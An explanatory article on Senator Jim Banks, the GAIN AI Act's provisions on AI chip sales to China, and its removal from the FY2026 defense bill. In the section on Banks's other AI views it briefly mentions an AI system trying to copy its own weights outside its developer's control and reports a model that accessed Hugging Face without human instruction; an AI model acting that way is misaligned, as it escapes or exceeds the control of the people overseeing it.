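# Senator Jim Banks and the GAIN AI Act on AI chip exports

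## Jim Banks and the dispute over AI chips for China, to August 2025

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana since January 2025, is the lead sponsor of the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. The bill would have let American buyers purchase advanced AI chips before chipmakers could sell them to customers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law after opposition from the White House and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In April 2026 Banks introduced a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which by early December 2026 was close to entering the next defense bill.

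Both bills came out of a dispute that began in 2022 over how much computing power American companies should be allowed to sell to China.

### AI chips, export licenses and the defense bill

An AI chip is a processor built for training AI models or running them in data centers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The bills use the term "advanced integrated circuit". Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes more chips. A company that is short of chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or turn customers away. Chips are easier to control than ideas or software because they are physical goods and very few companies can make them. Nvidia and its American rival AMD lead in design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of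 the manufacturing.

Many American firms also struggle to get advanced AI chips. *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, a critique of the bill by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, describes a market in which most of these chips go to a few very large cloud companies. Startups and universities rent computing time from those companies because high costs, opaque pricing and long waits keep them from buying their own chips.

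An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a given country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the list of controlled products and decides on license applications. A chip company that wants to sell a listed chip to a Chinese buyer has to tell BIS what it is selling, to whom and for what use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. For some products and destinations, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason not to.

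Export licensing relies heavily on what sellers tell the government about their customers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through shell companies. Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren then wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the case cast doubt on licensing decisions based on assurances from executives with money at stake (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

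BIS acts under laws that Congress passes, so Congress can tighten or loosen the controls by statute. In the Senate, such bills go to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The AI OVERWATCH Act went there the day Banks introduced it, according to the bill tracker Legilist's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Many bills never leave committee, so members try to attach measures that would never get a vote alone to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed this defense policy bill every year for more than six decades, and a president will rarely veto all of it over one clause. In November 2025, for example, House Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA to override state AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

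### Chip controls on China, 2022 to August 2025

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022, under President Joe Biden. (American Action Forum mistakenly attributes the limits on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to Donald Trump's first administration, which ended before Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022.) The rule required a license for chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and nearly the same computing power.

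BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, and an H100 scores roughly 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a score a little under 2,400. But it gave the chip large, fast memory, which BIS did not count and which matters a great deal for running a model after training.

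In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips. The Trump administration scrapped it in May. But Trump at first restricted chip sales to China more than Biden had. On April 14, 2025, Warren urged the Commerce Department to restrict the H20, arguing in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025) that Nvidia was selling to Chinese national champions "at the expense of U.S. startups and small businesses". The next day, news broke that the H20 now needed a license. Warren's letter cannot have been the cause, since the government had told Nvidia on April 9, but the GAIN AI Act would later rest on her complaint about American startups.

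The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses to sell the H20 to China, and in August Trump confirmed an unusual deal in which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, links the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate. China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24 percent of AMD's, according to American Action Forum.

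### Banks's path to the issue

Banks came to AI policy through his work on defense. As a Navy Reserve supply officer, he took leave from the Indiana state senate to serve in Afghanistan in 2014 and 2015. He entered the US House of Representatives in January 2017, where he served on the Armed Services Committee and later the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

Banks's first substantial work on AI came in 2020, when he and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired a group of eight House members reviewing the Pentagon's priorities. In its final report that September, the Future of Defense Task Force (2020) ranked China as the greatest threat to the US economy and national security for the next two to three decades. Its first recommendation was that the US "undertake and win the artificial intelligence race", with the Manhattan Project as the model. To do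 this, it mainly proposed changes to how the Pentagon buys things. For example, every major weapons program would have to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received funding. The task force also wanted tougher screening of foreign investment in AI.

Their second recommendation was that the United States lead the way to a global AI treaty, like the Geneva Conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the goal of having every nation that develops AI sign it. This looks surprising beside Banks's later views.

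Banks won his Senate seat in November 2024 with Trump's endorsement and about 59 percent of the vote. He joined the Banking Committee and the Armed Services Committee. Both seats were useful for changing export controls, since Banking has authority over them and Armed Services drafts the Senate's version of the NDAA.

### The 2025 letters to Nvidia

Within five months of taking office, Banks wrote to Nvidia with Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, about a May 2025 press report that the company planned a research center in Shanghai. Banks' office released the full text of their long letter to Huang on June 2 in *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

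The senators argued that Nvidia's most valuable property could leak through the Shanghai center. Because Nvidia designs chips and writes software while others do the manufacturing, that property consists of knowledge and digital files, which could leak without any shipment for an inspector to stop. They also argued that the center would train Chinese engineers who might go on to work for competitors. Their example was Biren Technology, a Chinese GPU maker founded by former Nvidia employees and now under US sanctions.

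The remaining argument was about compliance with export controls. According to press reports, the center would study Chinese customers' needs and the technical requirements for meeting the export rules. Banks and Warren feared this would lead to more chips designed to fall just below the limits, and warned that Nvidia risked violating "the spirit, if not the written word" of the controls. They asked whether the company was trying to raise its chips' AI capabilities substantially while staying below the thresholds, and requested answers by June 20. Nvidia had already said that its core designs would remain outside China. Designing a product to fit within a legal limit is lawful, however, and if the limit was set incorrectly, only BIS or Congress could change it.

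The senators sent a second letter on July 11, shortly before Huang traveled to China. The Star's *US senators warn Nvidia CEO about upcoming China trip* (2025) reported that they asked him not to meet companies suspected of undermining the chip controls, companies working with China's military or intelligence services, or any entity on the US restricted export list. Within days, Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales. The letters had not changed the policy, and Banks turned next to legislation.

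### His reasons for limiting sales

Banks most consistently cites military rivalry as his reason. When he released the Shanghai letter in June 2025, he said, "No American company should be helping the Chinese Communist Party close the AI gap." In May 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quoted him more bluntly describing an "AI arms race" whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority".

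Banks put American customers first in the GAIN AI Act. He argued in a September 2025 statement to National Review that the bill "puts America First by securing AI dominance at home" before critical technology goes to adversaries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025). When he introduced it as a standalone bill on November 6, 2025, he spoke of using American technology "to strengthen our own economy and security" first (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

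These two reasons lead to different policies. A ban is the obvious response to concern about the Chinese military, because a chip that no American wanted is as dangerous in Chinese hands as any other. If the concern is that American buyers are waiting for chips, sales to China are acceptable once those buyers have been supplied. The two policies have the same effect only when American demand is so high that no chips are left over, and whether that was the case in 2025 became one of the main points of dispute over the bill.

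Banks also presents his bills as serving Trump's agenda. He said in May 2026 that he was leading the AI OVERWATCH Act "to bolster President Trump's national security strategy". This has some basis, since the AI plan that the White House published in July 2025 included new export controls and the closing of loopholes in old ones, and National Review judged that Banks's bill seemed to fit that part of it. But the White House also cleared the H20 for sale that month. Banks and Warren had cited the April restriction on the H20 against Nvidia in their Shanghai letter, so by August Banks was defending a position that Trump had taken in April and dropped in July. Administration policy moved further from Banks's position in January 2026, when BIS made case-by-case licenses possible for the H200, a much stronger chip.

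In this conflict, Banks has directed his criticism mainly at the company. He addressed his 2025 letters to Huang, and PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reported that as recently as December 3, 2026, he accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings. His letters to the administration about AI tend to begin with praise.

### His other views on AI

Since the spring of 2026 Banks has also written about the dangers of AI itself, which is less common among congressional China hawks. His fullest statement is a letter of May 13, 2026 to five senior officials, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He wrote it after the appearance of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The letter cites "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control,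 and calls them especially salient as companies pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at everything. Banks asked what incidents companies should have to report, such as a system trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outside the company's control. He also asked what the government could do if a company withdrew from a voluntary agreement.

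In the same letter, Banks called for faster AI development. He wrote that AI that outperforms humans at AI research was perhaps the most meaningful threshold yet described, because such systems could improve themselves rapidly, and that America must reach it before China. He rejected arms control agreements with Beijing, citing the Communist Party's record of breaking commitments and the difficulty of checking compliance. This position contrasts sharply with the treaty he had put his name to in 2020. He remained open to talks if the United States raised only policies it would adopt alone, even knowing that China might cheat.

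In June Banks urged the administration to consider self-improving AI in any voluntary federal testing of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). In July he and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about security threats. Most of the bill concerns Chinese theft of American models, but the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) also lists "loss of operational control over advanced AI systems" among the risks. In August he wrote to the Treasury Secretary about oversight of unreleased models. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that had accessed Hugging Face, a site for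 sharing AI models, without human instruction. It took several days to identify the model as responsible.

Banks has voiced concern about losing control of AI, mostly by putting questions to the government, but has not discussed why a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. He raised this concern months after the fight over the GAIN AI Act. His public case for that bill was about China and American buyers, and it would be wrong to treat his later concern as part of it.

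Banks is calmer about jobs. Opening a Senate hearing on July 29, 2026, he said that mass displacement of workers had not begun, though hiring for entry-level jobs was somewhat weaker, and he asked for better labor statistics (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, 2026). He also returned to the need "to beat China in the AI race". He seems to have taken no prominent position on state AI laws or on harm to children from AI, two of the subjects other legislators have focused on most.

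## What the GAIN AI Act would require: the drafts of September and November 2025

Banks put the GAIN AI Act before the Senate in two versions. On September 2, 2025, he and Warren submitted the first as SA 3714, an amendment to the defense bill (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). On November 6 he introduced a rewritten version, S.3150, as a separate bill with five cosponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

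Both versions would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its licensing powers. Neither bans sales to China, but a seller applying for a license would have to certify that American buyers had the chance to buy the chips first and that none of them was still waiting on an overdue order. S.3150 sets out this procedure in more detail.

### The seller's steps under S.3150

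A seller would need a license to send a covered chip, or a server or other product containing one, to a buyer in a country of concern. The seller would also need a license if the buyer is elsewhere but the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in such a country, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

The countries of concern are Hong Kong, Macau, the countries on BIS's arms embargo list, and those in a separate BIS group for embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, counted 24 countries on the arms embargo list, including Iran, Russia, North Korea and Venezuela.

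Much of this was already law. Since November 2023, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, a rule it restated in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The new part of the bill is what the seller must do before applying for a license.

The seller first gives public notice that the chips are available, and American companies, universities and individuals then have at least 15 business days to ask for them. If one of them asks for any of the chips, the seller has to prefer that buyer to the Chinese one, as long as the American buyer takes "material steps to complete the purchase" within 15 business days of asking. The bill leaves BIS to explain what a material step is, but a deposit or a signed contract would presumably count. If an American buyer asks on the 15th business day and takes the full time to act, the process lasts 30 business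 days, or about six weeks.

The seller then certifies in its application that it has done this, and that:

- it has no backlog of American orders for the chip, or for a comparable chip that depends on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply;
- it cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months;
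- it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS must deny the license if the certification is missing. It can still deny the license if the seller provides the certification, because the bill does not require the agency to approve any sale.

BIS would rely on the seller's own statements, as it does elsewhere in export licensing. The bill tells the agency to set penalties for false statements and record-keeping rules, and it ties the 12-month forecast to what the seller knows, including what it has told investors. Transformer quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang telling investors in 2025 that "everything is sold out", a remark the company later walked back by distinguishing between chip sales and cloud rentals. Had the bill been law, a remark like that would have been hard to reconcile with a certification.

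### Which chips the bill covers

S.3150 covers any chip that BIS already lists in its main categories for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and any chip that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It also sets numerical limits. Some of these use performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters), so that a maker cannot stay under the limits by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one large one. Meeting any one of these tests brings a chip under the bill. The table applies four of the tests to two Nvidia chips, using approximate specifications.

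| Test in S.3150 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | No (2,368) | Yes (about 16,000) |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more | No (TPP too low) | Yes |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more | No (density about 2.9) | Yes |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more | Yes (about 4,000) | Yes (about 4,800) |

The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 times 16), 32 points below the nearest limit. But its memory moves data at almost three times the bill's limit, so the bill covers it. Two other tests, not in the table, set limits of 1,100 gigabytes per second for a chip's links to other chips and 1,700 for link and memory speed combined.

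The bill would require the same certification from the seller for every covered chip, even though an H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and a Blackwell chip has more still. By contrast, BIS's H200 rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

S.3150 excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which mostly matters for gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of roughly 5,300, above the bill's highest limit. The September draft had no such exclusion, so a seller of gaming cards to China would have had to offer them to Americans first. The exclusion would not change BIS's own controls on such cards.

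BIS could add new technical limits only after 36 months, a long time in this industry. It could partly avoid the wait by changing its own list of AI chips, which the bill refers to.

### A sale of 10,000 chips

Suppose an American chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 chips of the H20's class to a Chinese cloud company. The chipmaker publishes a notice. On the tenth business day, a startup in Ohio asks for 2,000 of the chips, and a week later it pays a deposit. No one else asks for any. Under the right of first refusal, the chipmaker has to sell the startup the 2,000 chips, and it can apply for a license to send the other 8,000 to China.

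Now suppose that a university has been waiting six months for 50 of the same chips, when the normal wait is four. The chipmaker cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog, so BIS has to deny the license to export the 8,000 chips to China. The bill sets no minimum size for a backlog. A single order counts if the buyer has put it in a purchase order, a contract or another normal commercial form that gives quantity, price and delivery time.

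The chipmaker's obvious remedy is to send the university its 50 chips and then apply, which is easy if it has them in stock. But the overdue order might be for a different chip. The H20 and the H200 belong to the same Hopper generation and need similar memory and packaging, so BIS could reasonably decide that they are comparable. An overdue American order for H200s would then block the sale of H20s to China until the chipmaker had made enough H200s to fill it.

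The backlog test is therefore a much stronger restriction than the right of first refusal, which gets most of the attention. In a severe shortage, some American order is nearly always late, so the test would act as a temporary ban on sales to China. Once supply caught up, the seller would face a delay of at most six weeks and some paperwork. This fits Warren's description of the measure, quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), as a step to address "the long wait times" American companies face.

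The test also has weak points. An order counts as late only if it exceeds "commercially standard production and delivery lead times". If a shortage becomes so bad that every chipmaker takes a year to deliver, a ten-month-old order is on time, so the official backlog shrinks even as buyers wait longer. The separate promise about production capacity might still stop the sale, depending on how BIS interpreted "critical". A company could also abuse the test to hold up a Chinese competitor, by placing an order it expected the seller to deliver late. The bill requires BIS to write rules for American buyers who exercise the right of first refusal in bad faith, but has no such requirement for backlog orders.

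### What Banks changed after September

The September amendment would have required licenses far more widely than S.3150. Sellers would have needed one to send a covered chip anywhere outside three groups of countries, mostly American allies and partners, so a sale to the United Arab Emirates would have required a license but a sale to Germany would not. S.3150 kept only the requirement for buyers tied to countries of concern.

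The meaning of "country of concern" also changed. In SA 3714, the certification applied to countries under "a comprehensive United States arms embargo" and to countries of concern. China evidently fell into the first group, although the amendment did not define the phrase. Countries of concern were those that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, is a likely example. A chipmaker's duty to put Americans first could therefore have depended on an intelligence assessment that it might never see. S.3150 uses a fixed list, which is easier to follow.

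The September text also based its requirements only on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could have bought them for a data center in Singapore without Americans getting priority. The later rule on headquarters covered such purchases.

SA 3714 opened with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It said that demand for AI chips "far exceeds the supply" and that sales to embargoed countries were using production capacity that could serve Americans. It called on the Commerce Department to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or above, and to restrict weaker ones for as long as American buyers were waiting. The statement included both of Banks's reasons for limiting sales, military rivalry and the needs of American customers. S.3150 has no equivalent statement, and its operative rules deal only with American customers.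 They would allow even an H200 to go to China if no American wanted it and BIS agreed.

Another change protects trade secrets. The September draft required the seller's notice to include the terms of the deal with the foreign buyer, including price and quantity, and BIS to set up an online portal where Americans could see these details and make requests. S.3150 does not require sellers to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. Chipmakers would therefore not have to reveal these details to competitors, but buyers might have to respond to a notice with no price on it. SA 3714 let Americans buy on the terms in the notice. S.3150 does not specify what they would pay, beyond its ban on better terms for foreigners, and BIS would have had to settle this in its regulations.

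The rewrite also made the seller's promises easier to keep. Under the September draft, the seller would have had to certify that it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans, and the draft set no time limit. The later text added the word "reasonably" and the 12-month limit. It also defined "backlog", which SA 3714 did not.

On October 23, Banks said in Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) that the rewrite did not alter the bill's intent, but "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways". The later version is stronger on Chinese subsidiaries and on the definition of a chip, which gained a simple limit of 4,800 and a reference to BIS's list. On most other points, it requires less of chipmakers.

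### The exemption for trusted American companies

S.3150 added a license exemption for American companies that run data centers abroad. BIS requires licenses for advanced chips going to many countries that are not under an arms embargo, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly because it fears that the chips will end up in China. An American cloud company building a data center there needs a license even for its own equipment. The bill would let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to such countries without a license, as long as it still owned and controlled them once they were running.

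To earn this status, a company would have to protect its chips against theft and diversion and go through an annual audit or attestation. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. It could place no more than half of its computing power, measured in total TPP, outside the United States. Under the Senate text, BIS would also be asked to include a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

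The conditions concern who owns the chips and do not cover who uses them. The bill does not stop a trusted company from renting computing time in its overseas data centers to a Chinese customer, since a rental does not move any chips.

S.3150 may also contain a drafting error. It waives licenses under section 742.4 of the export regulations, but BIS's main license requirement for AI chips is in section 742.6, which the House bill cites. If the Senate wording had become law unchanged, the exemption might have done much less than its drafters intended.

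### The text the Senate passed and the House bill

The defense bill that the Senate passed on October 9 almost certainly contained the September wording. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had included Banks's measure in his replacement text for the whole bill. That text was already pending in modified form on September 11, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) quoted phrases from the chip measure, such as "far exceeds the supply", that are in SA 3714 but not in S.3150.

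The tracking site Bill Sponsor, in *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025), lists dozens of changes that senators made to Wicker's text before they approved it, and describes none of them as about chip exports. LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) records that the whole bill then passed by 77 votes to 20, with the GAIN AI Act among its titles. Banks spoke about his rewrite two weeks later. The version that senators approved therefore most likely lacked the exemption for trusted companies, the exclusion of gaming chips and the protection of trade secrets.

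In September, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar proposed a House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which was nearly identical to SA 3714 but already had the simple TPP limit of 4,800. On October 31, he and the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which is close to S.3150. The House bill gives Americans 15 days to ask for the chips, not 15 business days, so the notice could end about a week sooner. Unlike S.3150, it states that they buy on the terms the seller is offering. It also has no clause on trade secrets.

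| | SA 3714 (September 2) | H.R. 5885 (October 31) | S.3150 (November 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License needed for | Most destinations outside three groups of allies and partners | Buyers tied to countries of concern | Buyers tied to countries of concern |
| Time for Americans to ask | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Period for foreseeable harm to US supply | No limit | 12 months | 12 months |
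| Chips not meant for data centers | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Trade secret clause | No | No | Yes |
| Trusted-company exemption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for BIS regulations | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| BIS may add technical limits | No provision | After 24 months | After 36 months |

### Which foreign customers would come second

The bill would give Americans priority only over sales to countries of concern, but many accounts describe it as putting them ahead of all foreign customers. The law firm Akin, in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), wrote that chipmakers would have to give US customers priority "before selling abroad", and Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) referred to access "before foreign buyers". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, used similar words in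 MacKenzie's September release, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Its October release, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, correctly limited the priority to sales to "countries of concern".

Both of Banks's drafts required the seller to certify that American customers had priority, but only for sales to embargoed countries or countries of concern. A chipmaker could fill a German or Japanese company's order without first offering those chips to an American startup that was waiting for some. SA 3714 required licenses for sales to much of the world, but a license for a sale to Brazil or Malaysia, for example, would not by itself have required the certification.

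One of the seller's promises does depend on how it treats customers in friendly countries. The ban on better prices or terms refers to "foreign persons" in general, not just the buyer in the license application. Read literally, it could stop a seller from certifying a sale to China if the seller had given a French company a discount on the same chip and Americans did not get that discount.

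## The fight over the FY2026 defense bill, September to December 2025

The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's defense bill from September 2, 2025, the day Banks and Warren submitted it, because Roger Wicker included it in his replacement text for the whole bill. This was a big advantage because the act, unlike most amendments, didn't need a vote to get in and would stay unless its opponents removed it.

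Wicker's wording may have differed slightly from SA 3714. ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, identified Wicker's version by a different amendment number. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025) and Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) both list a promise, absent from SA 3714, that foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American companies outside their home markets.

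### From the first draft to the Senate vote

Nvidia objected at once. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and should not return. The spokesperson also complained of "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply". On September 5, Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), asked the leaders of both chambers to drop the measure. ITI, which has 80 member companies, wrote to them three days later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) responded on September 9 with a letter to senators, cosigned by Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass.

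The House passed its own defense bill on September 10 by 231 votes to 196, without the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The next day, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, endorsed Banks's act.

By late September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Republican senators to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. Akin reported that the administration thought the measure would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China.

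Sacks did not succeed in the Senate, which passed the defense bill on October 9 with the GAIN AI Act included. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called this a setback for the industry. But the 77 to 20 vote was on the whole defense bill, and in December the Senate approved the final version, without the GAIN AI Act, by the same margin. The October vote therefore does not show how many senators supported the chip measure.

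### The House bill, the rewrite and the White House

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, unveiled the House companion bill on October 30, hours after Trump said he had discussed China's access to Nvidia chips with President Xi Jinping (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks*, 2025). That week, a group of former officials urged Congress to keep the measure in the defense bill. The group included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the National Security Council (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

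Banks introduced his rewritten text as a separate bill on November 6. Republicans Cotton and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania joined him, as did Democrats Warren, Chris Coons of Delaware and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. A separate bill had little chance of a vote so late in the year, so its main use was presumably to give negotiators a better text to adopt in the final defense bill.

The White House then stepped up its opposition. On November 19 Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing four sources, reported that Sacks had been leading the effort to drop the bill and now had the backing of the Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's relations with Congress. Administration officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and telling them to oppose the bill. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia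 Exports* (2025) confirmed the campaign the next day. Trump himself had taken no position as of November 13, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarized in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

Jensen Huang came to Washington on December 3. He argued against the GAIN AI Act in a meeting with Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*, and reporters found him outside the office of House Speaker Mike Johnson. The act's inclusion in the defense bill was already in doubt by then, and two sources told Nextgov/FCW that week that they did not expect it in the final text. The final bill did not include it. The House passed the defense bill 312 to 112, and the Senate followed on December 17 (Senate Republican Leader, 2025).

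Press accounts do not name the person who removed the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) identifies the two chambers' Armed Services Committees as the negotiators. Since Wicker had put the measure in the Senate bill, the resistance more likely came from the House, where the White House was making calls. The House bill had never contained the measure, so opponents could block it without winning a vote if they kept the House side from agreeing to it.

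It is unclear how much of this was the White House's doing. The same negotiators rejected a clause Sacks wanted that would have overridden state AI laws, so his support was not enough to get a measure into the bill. But keeping a measure out is easier, particularly when one chamber has not passed it.

### What the companies wanted

Microsoft supported the bill publicly. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the AI company Anthropic did too. Meta and Google took no position. AMD lobbied on export controls for China, according to Legis1, but seems to have said nothing publicly about this bill. AMD is a member of the SIA, which opposed the bill.

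These positions mostly follow commercial interest. Microsoft and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and compete with Chinese cloud companies. The November text would also have let them equip data centers in places like Abu Dhabi without a license for each shipment, if they qualified as trusted companies. Axios reported that both had responded well to the changes. Both belong to ITI, but ITI wrote its letter in September about the older text and stated in it that it was not giving any one company's position.

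AI developers were fairly quiet about the bill, even though it would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals for chips. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer in October that companies that want Nvidia's chips do not want to speak out, because "they can move you to the back of the line". He offered no example of Nvidia doing this. Anthropic had more freedom to speak out than most, since it also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google.

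Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2025 total covers all of its federal lobbying, so the amount it spent on the GAIN AI Act is unknown. Microsoft spent about twice as much, $10.1 million, so lobbying spending alone does not explain the result.

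In an interview at a defense conference in Indiana that fall, published in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition*, Banks said it concerned him that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" to lobby against the bill. He called the bill common sense and asked why the company would oppose it. Fedasiuk (2025), a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute who supported the bill, called Nvidia's concern commercially rational in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, writing that Chinese customers often pay premium prices and bargain less hard than the big American cloud companies.

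### Were American buyers waiting for chips?

The GAIN AI Act was based on the assumption that chipmakers were supplying foreign buyers at the expense of American customers. Nvidia replied that it would "never deprive American customers" to serve others, and that the bill would solve "a problem that does not exist".

The supporters' best evidence is in the September 9 letter, but most of it was old by the time Congress was debating the bill. Buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead in late 2024, almost a year before the debate. A May 2024 report described TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as full until 2025. The letter's only recent evidence was a forecast by some analysts, who expected the packaging bottleneck to last through 2028.

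The letter also quotes Huang's remark on August 27, 2025, that everything was sold out. Transformer gives a longer version of the quote, in which he goes on to describe AI startups "scrambling to get capacity". This makes Nvidia's later explanation about cloud rentals more believable. But a shortage of rentals still hurts the startups Warren and Banks were talking about. The shortage also suggests that cloud companies need more chips, unless something else is stopping them from installing the chips they have.

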